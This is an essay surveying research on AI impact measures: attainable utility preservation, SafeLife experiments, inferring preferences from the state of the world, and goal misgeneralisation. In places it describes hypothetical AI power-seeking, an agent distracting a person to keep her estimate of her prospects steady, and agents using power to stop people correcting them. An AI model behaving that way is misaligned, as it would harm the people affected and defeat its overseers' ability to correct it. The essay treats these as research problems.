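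An agent can also become useless in less obvious ways. Suppose that almost any new action makes people slightly more likely to switch the agent off. AUP counts being switched off as a large change, so the agent would take only the few actions that its operators already expect.

Shah presented his claim as a prediction about where the research would lead and did not prove it. A single objective measure that kept an agent both harmless and productive in a world as complex as ours would refute it. The claim persuaded Krakovna, who had more reason than most to resist it. On AXRP, she credited Shah with the point and said that a measure both value-agnostic and useful was "probably not possible". She did not think this made the project futile, because designers could build some information about human preferences into the measure.

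### Impact as a change in what someone can do

In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019), Turner argues that an event has an impact on someone if it changes their attainable utility, which is how well they can achieve what they want. He therefore thinks the objections about dust, molecules and weather concern the wrong quantity, namely how much the state of the world has changed. An event has to change something physical to matter to anyone, but most physical changes don't matter.

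He tests a rival theory, that impact is closely related to changes in the identities of objects, by asking readers to spend three minutes thinking of counterexamples. His own list includes losing your keys, being locked in a room, failing a critical exam and going blind. No important object turns into a different object in any of these cases, yet each one leaves a person able to do much less. He also regrets helping to popularize the vase example, because it encourages people to look for impact in the object rather than in what somebody wanted it for.

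A reader's comment under the essay gives the example of a pile of money. If somebody moves the money from fifty steps in front of you to fifty steps behind you, it makes little difference to you, since you can walk to either place. If the money is on the moon, you can't get at it, so moving it more than four light years to Alpha Centauri makes no difference to what you can buy.

On this account, the hurricane has an enormous impact because the people in the city can do far less after it, and the disturbed dust has none because nobody had plans for it. The account also gives the right answer for both buckets, but it gets all these results by referring to people's goals. Another commenter objected that an AI would need a detailed understanding of human values to work out impact in this sense. The commenter thought an AI without that understanding would either do nothing or make many mistakes,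 and found it unclear what the theory of impact would add if the AI already had it.

One reply in the discussion was that the understanding of what people care about could be rougher than full value learning requires. An agent that maximises a slightly wrong goal might cause a catastrophe, but the same error probably does less damage if the agent uses the goal only to measure its impact. Turner replied that his theory describes why people find things important, not what to build.

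Building it directly would also create a new problem, because an agent could protect people's *estimate* of what they can achieve by keeping them ignorant. In an example from the same discussion, a person is about to drive off a cliff and would realise it if she kept thinking. That realisation would sharply lower her estimate of her own prospects, so an agent designed to keep that estimate steady has a reason to distract her. Turner agreed that the formulas were not good enough to use as an explicit objective.

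### Catastrophe and power

AUP measures the agent's own abilities, so it doesn't have to refer to people's goals. It isn't obvious why this should protect anyone else. Turner explains it with his *catastrophic convergence conjecture*, which holds that when an agent pursues goals at odds with human interests as well as it can, those goals tend to lead to catastrophes because they give the agent reasons to seek power.

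The usual example is an agent that makes paperclips. Its goal has nothing to do with harming people, but it can make more paperclips if it controls the electricity supply and nobody can interfere with it. An agent with a quite different goal would benefit from the same things. If catastrophes happen this way, designers can prevent them without knowing what people value. They need to remove the agent's reason to gain power, and the agent can assess its own power.

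Turner imagines a paperclip-making agent that is penalised for any change in its power, in the everyday sense of the word. It would not build many factories or copy itself, because either would greatly increase what it could do. It can still earn some reward, so it would not sit idle either. The penalty favours a plan such as making an existing production line slightly more efficient. Butterfly effects are not a problem, because the agent is not trying to measure its effect on the weather. Distant events are not a problem either, because jumbling up a group of stars that nobody can ever reach would greatly change the state of the universe without changing the agent's power.

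This answers the critics for an idealised agent, but Turner says a gap remains between the idea and any formula for it. The gap can be wide in the AUP formula, which estimates power as the ability to achieve a set of auxiliary goals. If most of those goals concern dust, it estimates power over dust. The robot on the dusty floor therefore stood still, even though crossing a room gives a robot no power in the everyday sense.

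The conjecture also covers only part of what research on side effects set out to solve. A robot gains no power by breaking a vase or tipping special water into a pool, so a penalty on gaining power would not discourage either. Turner accepted this in 2018, when he wrote that a safe impact measure might leave us with misaligned agents that do small bad things instead of big ones. Somebody worried about human extinction would gladly accept that result, but it would be less attractive to a company that wants a household robot.

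An AI could also cause a catastrophe with power it already has. If a government had put an AI in charge of a system that can steer storms, the AI could send a hurricane into a city without gaining any new power. The conjecture allows for such cases, because it says only that catastrophes *tend* to come through seeking power.

### One auxiliary goal in SafeLife

The arguments so far don't show how badly irrelevant changes interfere in practice. The most ambitious early test of a value-agnostic measure was a 2020 study by Turner and colleagues, which moved AUP from gridworlds with dozens of states to an environment with billions.

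In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) had built that environment from the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway. Each square of a grid is alive or dead. A dead square with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and a live square with fewer than two or more than three live neighbours dies. These rules produce patterns that sit still, oscillate or spread unpredictably.

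In SafeLife, an agent walks around such a grid and adds or removes live cells. Depending on the level, it earns three points for each cell it creates in a blue target area or one point for each red cell it removes. Green patterns often lie next to where it works. They are fragile and don't affect the reward, so a careless agent tends to wreck them. Some levels also contain *spawners*, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

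To score side effects, the researchers compare the green cells at the end of a round with those that would have been there if the agent had never acted. The score, which the agent never receives, is roughly how far one would have to move cells to turn one arrangement into the other. Disturbing a single green pattern adds about 4 to the score.

Turner and colleagues could not give every state a random number, as they had in the crate experiment, because no agent could learn to pursue such a goal among billions of states. They generated a goal in another way:

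1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps while the researchers collected images of the screen.
2. They trained an *autoencoder* on the images. This is a neural network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the image from them. Theirs compressed each image into one number, and that number became the auxiliary reward.
3. A second network spent a million steps learning how much of this reward the agent could obtain from different situations.
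4. The agent trained on the real task for 3.9 million steps with the AUP penalty, while λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

The researchers compared these agents with agents that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty, and scored both on the levels they had trained on.

| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | AUP's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, no spawners | 28% | Higher |
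| Create cells, no spawners, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells, with spawners | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells, no spawners | About 75% | About the same |

A single goal unrelated to green cells reduced the damage to them on all four tasks, with little or no loss of reward on three. This was surprising in 2020 because Wainwright and Eckersley had found a trade-off between performance and safety when they penalised agents for every cell that differed from its starting value. In levels with spawners, their agents would destroy a spawner rather than let it create new cells.

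Turner and colleagues included a similar penalty for comparison. It protected the green cells better than AUP on two of the tasks without spawners, where the agent causes nearly every change to the grid. But agents with this penalty earned less reward, and they usually earned none when there were spawners.

AUP's results depended on λ here too. The agent was more cautious with a final weight of 0.5 than with 0.1, and at higher weights it stopped moving, as the robot on the dusty floor did.

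Turner and colleagues suggest that one arbitrary goal can protect green cells because an agent's abilities are strongly correlated. Destroying a pattern may reduce what the agent can achieve on a wide range of goals, in which case measuring almost any one of those goals will detect the loss. By contrast, the 1,000-goal example assumed that breaking the vase affected only one goal. If it had affected 300, the ten dust goals would not have mattered.

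How strongly abilities are correlated probably depends on the kind of damage. Burning down a house interferes with most of what anyone might do in it, while breaking a vase interferes with very little. The conjecture about power also relies on this correlation, because power is useful for nearly every goal. A value-agnostic measure is therefore more plausible as protection against disasters than against minor damage such as a broken vase.

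However, the evidence for correlation in SafeLife is indirect. If correlation were the whole explanation, adding more auxiliary goals should not have hurt performance, but agents with four or eight goals did worse than agents with one. Turner and colleagues had not expected this and could not explain it. They also noticed that AUP agents sometimes learned the task faster than agents without a penalty, and wondered whether the penalty was acting partly as a hint about the task, which would have nothing to do with impact.

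### What the state representation contributed

The auxiliary reward contained no information about human preferences, but it depended on a human-designed description of the world. We can separate the autoencoder's contribution from that of the screen it learned from.

Turner and colleagues also tested a version without the autoencoder, in which the auxiliary reward was a randomly weighted sum of the brightness of different parts of a shrunken screen image. It reduced side effects only slightly on the three tasks without spawners, and made practically no difference on the removal task. The paper contradicts itself about the levels with spawners, first describing the results as extremely poor and then reporting 48% fewer side effects than an unpenalised agent. A goal based on how the parts of the screen vary together seems to have worked better than a goal drawn at random over the same screen.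 Nobody told the autoencoder which cells mattered, so this counts in favour of value-agnostic measures. But it also means that the goal that worked was less random than the term "random goal" suggests.

No experiment measured the screen's contribution separately. The screen shows cells, crates, walls, spawners, an exit and the agent, all of which Wainwright and Eckersley included for a reason. It shows no dust or air, and nothing smaller than a cell. The closest thing to an irrelevant factor is the random yellow cells, and AUP's good results among them are evidence that noise alone does not make it fail. But the spawners produce yellow cells whether or not the agent acts, while the dust in the example caused problems because every useful action disturbed it.

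Wainwright and Eckersley also decided what would count as harm. They write that a full account of side effects would need theories of causality and moral responsibility, and that they wanted only a rough measure that matched human intuition. They chose to score damage to green patterns, which do not recover, and designed the yellow ones to grow back after a disturbance. They considered it cheating to penalise an agent simply for touching green cells, because they wanted agents to learn for themselves which damage is hard to reverse.

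This makes SafeLife a good test of whether an agent can recognise lasting damage, but a poor test of whether lasting damage is what people care about, because the designers made the two coincide. Apart from the red cells, which the agent is supposed to remove, SafeLife has no fragile pattern that people would be happy to lose, as they would a bucket of ordinary water.

*HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether language-model agents will give up resources to avoid killing animals. It notes that the earlier SafeLife benchmark records whether an agent destroys the blocks in its path, but not what the agent would give up to spare them. HarvestBench's designers had to decide beforehand that an animal's death matters more than a broken block, and an agent could not work that out by counting changed cells.

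### Measuring change and measuring loss

Some changes are harmless or welcome, so we could measure lost value instead of change. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* does this. Like an impact measure, it starts from what would happen without the agent, but it then evaluates that course of events by the designer's own standards. The result is the *baseline value*, written $V^{\varnothing}$. An agent that does worse than this has done harm.

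A robot that knocks over a vase does slightly worse than the baseline, and nobody would call that a catastrophe, so the definition needs a second reference point. This is the *orthogonal value*, $V^{\perp}$, the value of a very simple course of events that has no connection with what the designer wants. In the game Minecraft, a player might spend months building a city. Filling every position in the world with a randomly chosen block would leave no trace of it. The result would not be the worst one possible, since random blocks are also unlikely to form a city that the player would detest. But everything she had built would be gone. An outcome with value *V* is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

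$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\varnothing}$$

The paper calculates the baseline and orthogonal values for a small example. The state of the world is a position on a 48-by-48 grid, and the designer likes positions near one favourite square and dislikes those near another. People have already brought the state fairly close to the favourite square and would keep moving it closer without the agent. The baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that achieves a value of 3.9 or less is catastrophic to degree one half.

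The same grid shows that the size of a change does not determine how much value is lost. Suppose the state is five squares from the favourite square and far enough from the disliked one to ignore it. By the paper's formula, the designer's reward is then about 0.61 per step. Moving the state five squares closer raises the reward to 1, and moving it five squares further away lowers it to about 0.14, but a measure of distance scores both moves the same. Value can also be lost without any change. Of the baseline value of 7.8, about 4.1 comes from the position in which the agent finds the world, and the other 3.7 comes from improvements that people would go on to make. An agent that froze the world as it found it would lose that 3.7.

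The paper does lend some support to value-agnostic caution, because it bears out Amodei and colleagues' point about disrupting a status quo that suits people. That is a reason to be suspicious of large changes in general, including changes to things nobody thought to mention, but it is little help in judging a particular change, such as spilling a bucket.

The definition relies on the designer's true reward function, which designers do not know how to write down. Researchers can use the definition to prove theorems about when a misaligned agent would be catastrophic, but they cannot use it as a penalty in an agent's reward, because the agent could calculate that penalty only if it already had the true reward function.

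## If human values must be put in, what does an impact measure add?

If an impact measure needs information about what people care about, designers might do better to use that information to teach the agent what people want, and leave out the impact penalty.

Daniel Filan made this objection in 2019, before he interviewed Krakovna on AXRP. He argued that, because of butterfly effects, an impact measure must describe the world much as people do when they judge it in order to pick out the effects that matter. He suspected that this would take about as much human input as *value learning* (inferring what people want from their choices, statements, feedback or surroundings), and that anyone who had done value learning wouldn't need the impact measure. He called this an impression more than a belief.

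A writer who goes by Vaniver raised a related objection, that dividing a problem in two helps only if you can solve each part without the other. Vaniver thought that a full solution to the problem of making AI do what people want would probably include an impact measure, but that working on the measure separately did not bring that solution closer.

Turner asked why it wouldn't be enough to get the penalty right. Vaniver answered that an agent will accept a large, correctly calculated penalty if a mistake has made the reward even larger. In the worked example with four auxiliary goals, the shortcut through the vase gains 0.125 over the detour and incurs a penalty of 0.25λ, so at λ = 1 the robot spares the vase. If the designer accidentally makes the door worth 10 points instead of 1, the shortcut gains 1.25 and the robot breaks the vase, although the penalty is unchanged. Armstrong and Levinstein's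 proposed cap on task reward would limit such mistakes, but to set it, the designer needs a rough idea of what the task is worth compared with the things the agent might damage.

In the same discussion, Krakovna gave up the requirement that an impact measure be value-agnostic. She thought it mattered more that designing one be easier than value learning in general, and she suggested two ways this might be true. Designers could choose auxiliary goals that cover a broad sample of what people care about and rely on generalisation for the rest. Or the agent could work out from the state of the world which changes people had been avoiding.

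### Inferring a preference from an unbroken vase

People have usually lived in a place for some time before a robot arrives. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that uses this fact to learn what the robot should leave alone. In its main example, Alice asks a new robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the middle of the room. The robot sees that the vase is intact. If Alice didn't mind breaking it, she would probably have knocked it over by now, so she probably does mind.

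The algorithm, called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), works as follows:

1. The designer lists *features* of a state, such as the number of broken vases, whether someone is standing on a carpet, and which door they have reached. The robot assumes that Alice's reward is a weighted sum of these features and tries to find the weights, written θ.
2. The robot assumes that Alice usually picks the better action, though not always. The probability that she takes an action is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its Q-value, so she chooses at random between equally good actions and rarely takes a much worse one.
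3. For any candidate weights, the robot considers every series of states and actions that could have led to the state it now sees, $s_0$, and adds up their probabilities:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0} p(\text{history} \mid \theta)$$

4. It adjusts the weights step by step to make this sum larger, while a prior over the weights discourages extreme values.
5. It adds the weights it has found to the reward the designer wrote, $\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{Alice}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{spec}}$, and plans with the total. Here λ multiplies the task reward, so a larger λ makes the robot less cautious.

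Made-up numbers show how strong the evidence can be. Suppose Alice has two equally short ways across the room, one of which goes through the vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, she picks each way half the time, so the vase has a 0.5 chance of surviving one crossing. If breaking it would lose her 3 points, she avoids it with a probability of about 0.95. After one crossing, an intact vase is only about twice as likely if she cares. After ten crossings, its chance of survival is about 0.6 if she cares and 0.001 if she doesn't, so an intact vase is about 600 times as likely if she cares.

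The same reasoning handles the dust example, where random auxiliary goals failed. The dust on a floor lies much as it would if nobody cared where it was, so the robot has no reason to give the dust's position any weight. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation (AUP) can't make this distinction, because they depend on what the agent could do next and not on what people have been doing until now.

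### What the robot learned, and what it missed

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in five gridworlds, one of which had an easy and a hard version. They compared it with an agent that followed only the specified reward, one with a penalty for any change in the features, and one with relative reachability. They tuned λ for every method, so the results show how each performs at a good setting.

| Test | Specified reward only | Penalty on any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
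|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the shortest path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train that moves by itself | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to harvest, with no task specified | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, and the task reward covers this | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, and the task reward omits this | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
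| Vase that Alice never had reason to pass | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the toy train test, the agent penalized for any change broke the train immediately so that it would stay where it was. In the battery tests, both penalties treated putting a battery into the train as a side effect. RLSP inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, because one battery was gone and the train was still running. The clearest advantage of using information about people is that the robot can make changes they want as well as avoid ones they don't.

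RLSP failed in the last test because the vase was nowhere near Alice's route. The vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so the robot learned nothing about her preference and broke it. Relative reachability protected the vase because it penalises losses whether or not anyone has shown that they mind. RLSP no longer failed when the robot did not know where Alice had started. The robot then had to consider starting points from which she could easily have broken the vase, so finding it intact was evidence that she cared about it.

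The robot also has to guess how long Alice has been acting. If it guesses too short a time, it learns little, because one or two actions could serve many goals. If it guesses too long, it still learns what to leave alone but gets worse at learning what to do. For example, if it believes Alice spent 100 steps collecting two apples, it concludes that she doesn't care much about apples. This gives Krakovna's claim some support because, at least in these gridworlds, the preferences needed for avoiding side effects were easier to infer than those needed for choosing tasks.

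However, RLSP doesn't separate the two. It learns a single reward function that covers both the vase and the apples, which makes it a form of value learning. Shah and colleagues were unsure whether they wanted a robot to take on tasks it had inferred, since it might harvest apples when Alice had asked for something else. They suggested splitting her reward into her task and the conditions she kept to while doing it. Different people in a building have different tasks but probably all want to avoid breaking vases, so a robot might find the conditions by looking for what those people have in common. The conditions would then be an impact measure in Krakovna's sense. Nobody had yet built such a system, so Vaniver's objection that the problem remained undivided still applied.

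Keeping the learned weights separate from the task reward also lets people inspect them. When Shah and colleagues did so, they found that RLSP had given a small positive weight to standing on carpets, because Alice's likely routes crossed them. It had also inferred that she disliked batteries, since it could hardly distinguish that from wanting the train to run. A designer who saw these weights could delete them before the robot acted. But this is easy only because a person chose and named the features. A neural network that learned its own features would be much harder to check.

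The method has other limits. The robot must already know how its environment works, or it can't tell whether a person or nature produced what it sees. It must also be able to list all the states. And RLSP can miss things that people value but did nothing to produce. We want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but people didn't put it there, so RLSP would not infer that we want it. Shah and colleagues thought this mattered little for household robots but might matter for more capable systems.

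Lindner, Shah and colleagues removed some of these limits in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021). Their agent learned its own features and used a trained model to guess which actions might have led to a state, so it no longer had to consider every possible history. In MuJoCo, a physics simulator, it could reproduce a specific skill after seeing a single state from a perfect performance of that skill. This shows that the idea can work outside gridworlds, but it is weaker evidence about side effects, because reproducing a skill is a different problem from learning what to leave alone.

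### Asking people, and protecting what they can do

A robot that can't infer a preference can ask about it, and in 2018 Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh proposed a way to do this. Their agent knows its task but is unsure which features of its surroundings people would mind it changing. It starts by treating every feature it is unsure about as off limits. It then works out which of those limits rule out a better plan, and asks about the ones where a wrong guess could have the worst result. It never asks about a feature, such as a vase, that no good plan would change.

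Having the agent ask people for permission supports the claim that designers don't need to specify all of human values. "May I move this box?" is much easier to answer than "What do you want?", and the robot on the dusty floor would need only one answer to stop taking dust into account. But someone has to list the features first, and the person answering has to understand the consequences of saying yes. They might let the robot move a box, for example, but refuse if they knew it was propping up a shelf.

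Other researchers have tried to protect what people can do without finding out exactly what they want. In her talk *Epistemic Side Effects*, Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto defines negative side effects as undesirable changes that the agent's explicit objective allows. Her collaborator Parand Alizadeh Alamdari led work published in 2022 in which an agent also considers how well others could do in the same environment afterwards. The designer supplies a probability distribution over what those others might want, so the agent doesn't need to know their actual goals.

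A tall robot that tidies a kettle onto a high shelf shows how this differs from AUP. The robot can still reach the kettle, so its own abilities hardly change and AUP penalises it very little. A shorter person who wants tea can't reach it, and a measure of *her* options would register that loss. Such a measure is closer to Turner's account of why things matter to people. But the designer has to tell the agent who else is around, how tall they are and roughly what they might want. That is less than a complete account of their values, but much more than a set of random goals.

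### When the true goal arrives later

Filan's objection treats value learning as an alternative to an impact measure, but learning takes time, and the agent has to do something in the meantime. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) describes this situation as a game between a person who knows the true reward function and an assistant who has only a probability distribution over possible reward functions. At a random time the person reveals the true one, and the assistant then pursues it as well as possible. The problem is to decide what the assistant should do before then.

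They prove that the best policy trades off two quantities. One is the reward the assistant expects to earn while it waits, averaged over the possible goals. The other is how well, on average, it could pursue whichever goal it eventually hears. If the chance of hearing the true goal is the same number *p* at every step, the assistant should act as if its reward in state *s* were

$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\bar{R}(s) + p\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s)\big]$$

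with its usual discount factor γ multiplied by 1 − *p*. Here $\bar{R}(s)$ is the average reward for being in *s*, and $V^*_R(s)$ is the most the assistant could earn from *s* if the true reward function turned out to be *R*.

Suppose that a robot is looking after a room until its owner returns with instructions, and it can either clear out the old furniture or keep it. Averaged over everything she might want, an empty room is worth 0.6 per step while the robot waits, and a furnished one is worth 0.5. Once she returns, the robot can earn 6.5 on average if the furniture is gone and 7.5 if it's still there, because some of her possible plans need it. Let *p* be the chance that she returns at each step. If *p* is 0.05, clearing the room scores 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 6.5, or about 0.90, and keeping the furniture scores 0.85, so the robot clears the room. If *p* is 0.2, the scores are 1.78 and 1.90,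 so it keeps the furniture. The scores are equal when *p* is about 0.09, which means an average wait of 11 steps. A robot that expects instructions soon should therefore take more care to keep its options open.

We can rewrite the same solution to look like an impact measure:

$$\bar{R}(s_i) - \frac{p}{1-p}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s^{\varnothing}_i) - V^*_R(s_i)\big]$$

where $s^{\varnothing}_i$ is the state the assistant would have reached by following a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. The fraction takes the place of λ. Until now, λ has been a number that designers find by trial and error, but here it is the odds that the next step will bring the true goal. In the furniture example, the robot keeps the furniture when the odds are better than 1 to 10.

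This is probably the best answer to the claim that value learning makes impact measures redundant. Even an agent that is certain to learn the right goal has a reason to avoid closing off options before then. But the result doesn't justify AUP as it stands. The formula doesn't take the absolute value of the difference, so the assistant gains by becoming more capable, whereas AUP would penalise it for doing so. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't derived any existing measure as a solution to the game, and they describe choosing the baseline and which changes to count as "more of an art than a science".

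The game also leaves out the danger that led Turner to penalise gains. It assumes that the true goal arrives at a moment the assistant can't influence. In reality, an agent with more power might use that power to stop people from correcting it, or might go so far away that they could no longer reach it. The paper mentions both possibilities as reasons an agent should sometimes not maximise its power.

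#### The test on unseen goals

Turner and colleagues then used two gridworlds to test whether AUP does well by the standard of this game. One contains the crate that an agent can push into a corner, and the other contains a person pacing back and forth whom the agent can bump into. They compared AUP agents with agents that followed only the task reward. Each agent acted for ten steps, and the researchers then calculated how well it could pursue a goal it had never seen.

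The researchers tried 1,000 random goals. AUP did better than the other agent on 78% of them in the crate world, but on only 49% in the world with the pacing person, where the median difference was almost zero. The researchers were unsure why the results differed. They also tested a goal that rewards reaching the target and penalises the side effect. AUP did far better on this goal, as they expected, since Turner had designed AUP to pass such tests. When they reversed every reward in that goal, AUP did only slightly worse than the other agent, so it had kept its ability to pursue both a goal and its exact opposite.

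Testing on random goals favored AUP, because the researchers drew them from the same distribution as the auxiliary goals in its penalty. Even so, AUP had no clear advantage in one of the two worlds. A stronger test would use the kinds of goals people have.

#### Where the values went

The distribution over possible goals now takes the place of a list of human values. If most of the goals in it concern dust, the assistant will keep its options open about dust. If the average reward under the distribution, $\bar{R}$, is the same in every state, the assistant has no task to perform while it waits, so it should spend all its time preserving and increasing its options.

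The task reward therefore has to contain some information too. In the comparison with AUP, it represents the average of all the goals the designer might have. If most people dislike broken vases, that average would include a penalty for breaking them, so a reward that omits vases isn't the true average. The theorem describes what an agent should do when its uncertainty is accurate, but side effects usually come from designers who left something out without realising it.

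Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution is hard to specify in practice. They hope that existing methods do reasonably well whatever the distribution turns out to be. If this were true, designers would need only a very rough idea of human values, and Krakovna's claim that an impact measure is easier would hold. The experiment with random goals is a first attempt to test this, and its results are mixed.

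### Two remedies for a bad objective

Marklund and colleagues give a reason to doubt that designers could learn human values before switching the agent on. They consider a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. An outcome in their model is the whole future record of requests, data and logs, so describing one safe outcome might take terabytes. The agent may be unable to bring about that outcome, so it needs alternatives, perhaps millions or billions.

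Their main theorem assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other, which is clearly untrue of human preferences. They extend the proof to cases where the agent can generalise within a group of similar outcomes. They argue that this ability helps the coding agent little, because when one outcome is out of reach, similar ones probably are too. Someone who expects an agent to generalise much more broadly from what people tell it can reject this argument, and therefore the conclusion that the cost is prohibitive.

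The first of their two remedies is to constrain the agent's capabilities. They start from policies chosen without any knowledge of the environment or of what the designer wants. These policies are useless but harmless, like a robot that falls over and stays down. They then let the agent pursue its flawed objective but penalise it for moving away from those policies. They prove that, under a mild condition, even an objective built from very little information can lead to better results than the harmless policies if the constraint is set correctly. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, guarantees that a suitable setting exists for some objective of that kind but doesn't show how to find it. Choosing λ presents the same difficulty.

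Their penalty depends on how far the agent's behaviour strays from harmless behaviour, while an impact measure depends on the behaviour's effects on the world. Abram Demski, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had compared similar approaches in 2019. He preferred to make agents optimise less hard, because an agent with an impact penalty still optimises a flawed objective as hard as it can and will find any flaw in the penalty too. But he thought that an agent that merely optimises less hard could cause a catastrophe through negligence, whereas a low-impact agent would actively avoid it. If it counts the right consequences, an impact measure therefore gives an agent a reason to avoid catastrophes, which a limit on effort does not.

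The second remedy is to keep learning the designer's preferences while the agent works. The designer can correct the agent after watching it. The agent can also ask when it is unsure, as in Zhang, Durfee and Singh's small example, or learn from its surroundings, as in RLSP's small vase example. Marklund and colleagues leave for future work the question of when continual learning prevents a catastrophe. Until the agent has learned enough, it faces the same problem as in the delayed-goal game, so it still needs some form of caution.

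### What would a working measure be for?

Critics and defenders of impact measures often have different uses in mind. Matthew Barnett distinguished four in his 2019 essay *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment*.

The first is as a *regulariser*, which in machine learning is a term that discourages a model from drawing strong conclusions from limited data. Barnett imagines an AI that is still learning what people want. It starts by doing the laundry and the dishes, and the designers reduce the penalty as the AI gathers evidence, so that it might eventually run a company. This fits well with the delayed-goal game, where caution makes sense because the agent doesn't yet know its goal. Filan's objection is weakest here, since the penalty is only meant to last until value learning has succeeded.

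The second use is as a safety measure during training and testing. A half-trained system may have picked up a goal nobody intended, and a penalty could limit the damage it does before anyone notices. Evan Hubinger points out in *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* (2019) that designers normally add the penalty to the training objective, which may not help much if the system has ended up pursuing a different one. Barnett wanted to build the penalty into whatever goal the system developed, but admitted he found it hard to imagine exactly how.

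Third, an impact measure could limit what a narrow AI does to the world. It might let a question-answering system give people important information without manipulating events, or let a system carry out one large task and then stop. Barnett was less optimistic about this use because it would take a lot of coordination. Competitors could build systems without the penalty, and those systems would probably get more done. Turner had listed the same worry, that if people know how to build powerful AI but not how to make it share their aims, the first developer to weaken the penalty too far or remove it could ruin things for everyone.

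The last use of an impact measure is to help researchers think more clearly, even if no real system ever includes one. One commenter on Barnett's essay agreed that a low-impact AI couldn't do very ambitious things, but thought the research was exciting mainly for what it might teach researchers about related questions.

Hubinger gives an example of such a use. Much like Filan, he was sceptical of impact penalties because he thought a penalty would have to capture basically everything people care about, and he couldn't see what it would then add. But he noticed that the mathematics of AUP could be used to test whether a way of making decisions helps some goals more than others. AUP takes the average size of the changes in how well an agent can achieve various goals. Hubinger would instead take the standard deviation of the changes, which measures how much they differ from each other. If an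 AI improves the prospects of four goals by 0.3 each, the average change is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0. If it improves two of them by 0.6 and the others not at all, it favours some goals over others. The average is still 0.3, but the standard deviation rises to 0.3.

The formula is only a starting point. A reader pointed out that some goals, such as building perpetual motion machines, are impossible whatever an AI does. Including these goals in the formula would make even an impartial AI look biased.

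### Ordinary harms and gradual loss of control

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, argued that AUP avoids the difficulty of defining side effects by trying to prevent only catastrophes. An AI that is safe only in this way could still do a lot of ordinary damage, so it wouldn't be suitable for everyday jobs such as inventing a better widget or helping someone succeed in life. People would have to reserve it for work that reduces the risk of human extinction, where some lesser harm might be acceptable.

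For ordinary jobs, designers would still need value learning. Researchers who disagree about whether impact measures are worth pursuing may therefore be judging them by different standards, as Dai himself suspected.

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, doubted that impact measures would prevent the catastrophes he considered most likely. He wanted AI to help people negotiate agreements, manage new technologies and improve their institutions, all of which would change the world a great deal. In the future he feared, AI makes the world change faster and become more complicated until people no longer understand it. They have to rely on AI to get anything done and lose the ability to choose their future. He couldn't see why this future should involve more objective impact than the good one. Both involve enormous change, so a penalty strong enough to prevent the bad one would probably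 prevent the good one too.

He did describe a situation in which low impact would be exactly what people needed. In it, everyone would have the technology to transform the world quickly but would have agreed not to use it, and the remaining danger would be transforming the world by accident. He thought this possible but unlikely, though someone very pessimistic about other approaches might still consider it the best hope.

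Turner's account of impact is a partial reply. If impact means a change in how well people can get what they want, a future in which they lose control has a large negative impact and a good future has a large positive one. With a measure of *people's* options, like the one in Alizadeh Alamdari's work, we could in principle tell these futures apart. Hubinger's measure might also help, because he worried that AI would serve easily specified goals better than the other things people value, and that those goals would gradually prevail.

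Even so, it is hard to prevent a gradual loss by penalising individual actions. Suppose each of a hundred decisions reduces people's ability to steer events by 1%, so that together they reduce it to about 37% of what it was. The penalty for each decision is at most 0.01λ, and an agent will make all hundred if each brings a benefit worth more than that. If a hundred companies each have an agent that makes one of the decisions, no agent incurs more than one small penalty. To prevent this, designers would have to give much more weight to people's control over their future than to the convenience they get by giving it up, which is a value judgement.

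## Does side-effect avoidance carry over to new situations?

Suppose a cleaning robot trains in a hundred houses with a penalty for breaking things, and every vase in those houses stands on a table. By the end of training it breaks nothing. It then starts work in a new house with a vase on the floor and a glass sculpture by the door.

A robot trained with an impact penalty might still cause damage in a new house, for either of two reasons. The penalty formula might not penalize breaking a sculpture, because none of its auxiliary goals involves one. Or the formula might penalize the right things, but the robot has learned a different rule. If every vase in training stood on a table, a robot that avoided breaking vases and a robot that avoided tables would have received the same penalty, so training didn't favor either rule. A robot that learned to avoid tables may walk into a vase on the floor.

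Both failures are examples of the *generalisation problem*, which is that finite training doesn't determine how an agent will behave in situations unlike those it has met. A designer who solved the dust and bucket-of-water problems, which concern the formula itself, would still need some assurance that an agent trained with the formula would act cautiously in new situations.

### The coin at the end of the level

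Training an agent on a correct objective does not guarantee that it will pursue that objective in new situations. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earns 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

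This is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The designers had described the task correctly, since the reward was always for getting the coin. But "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

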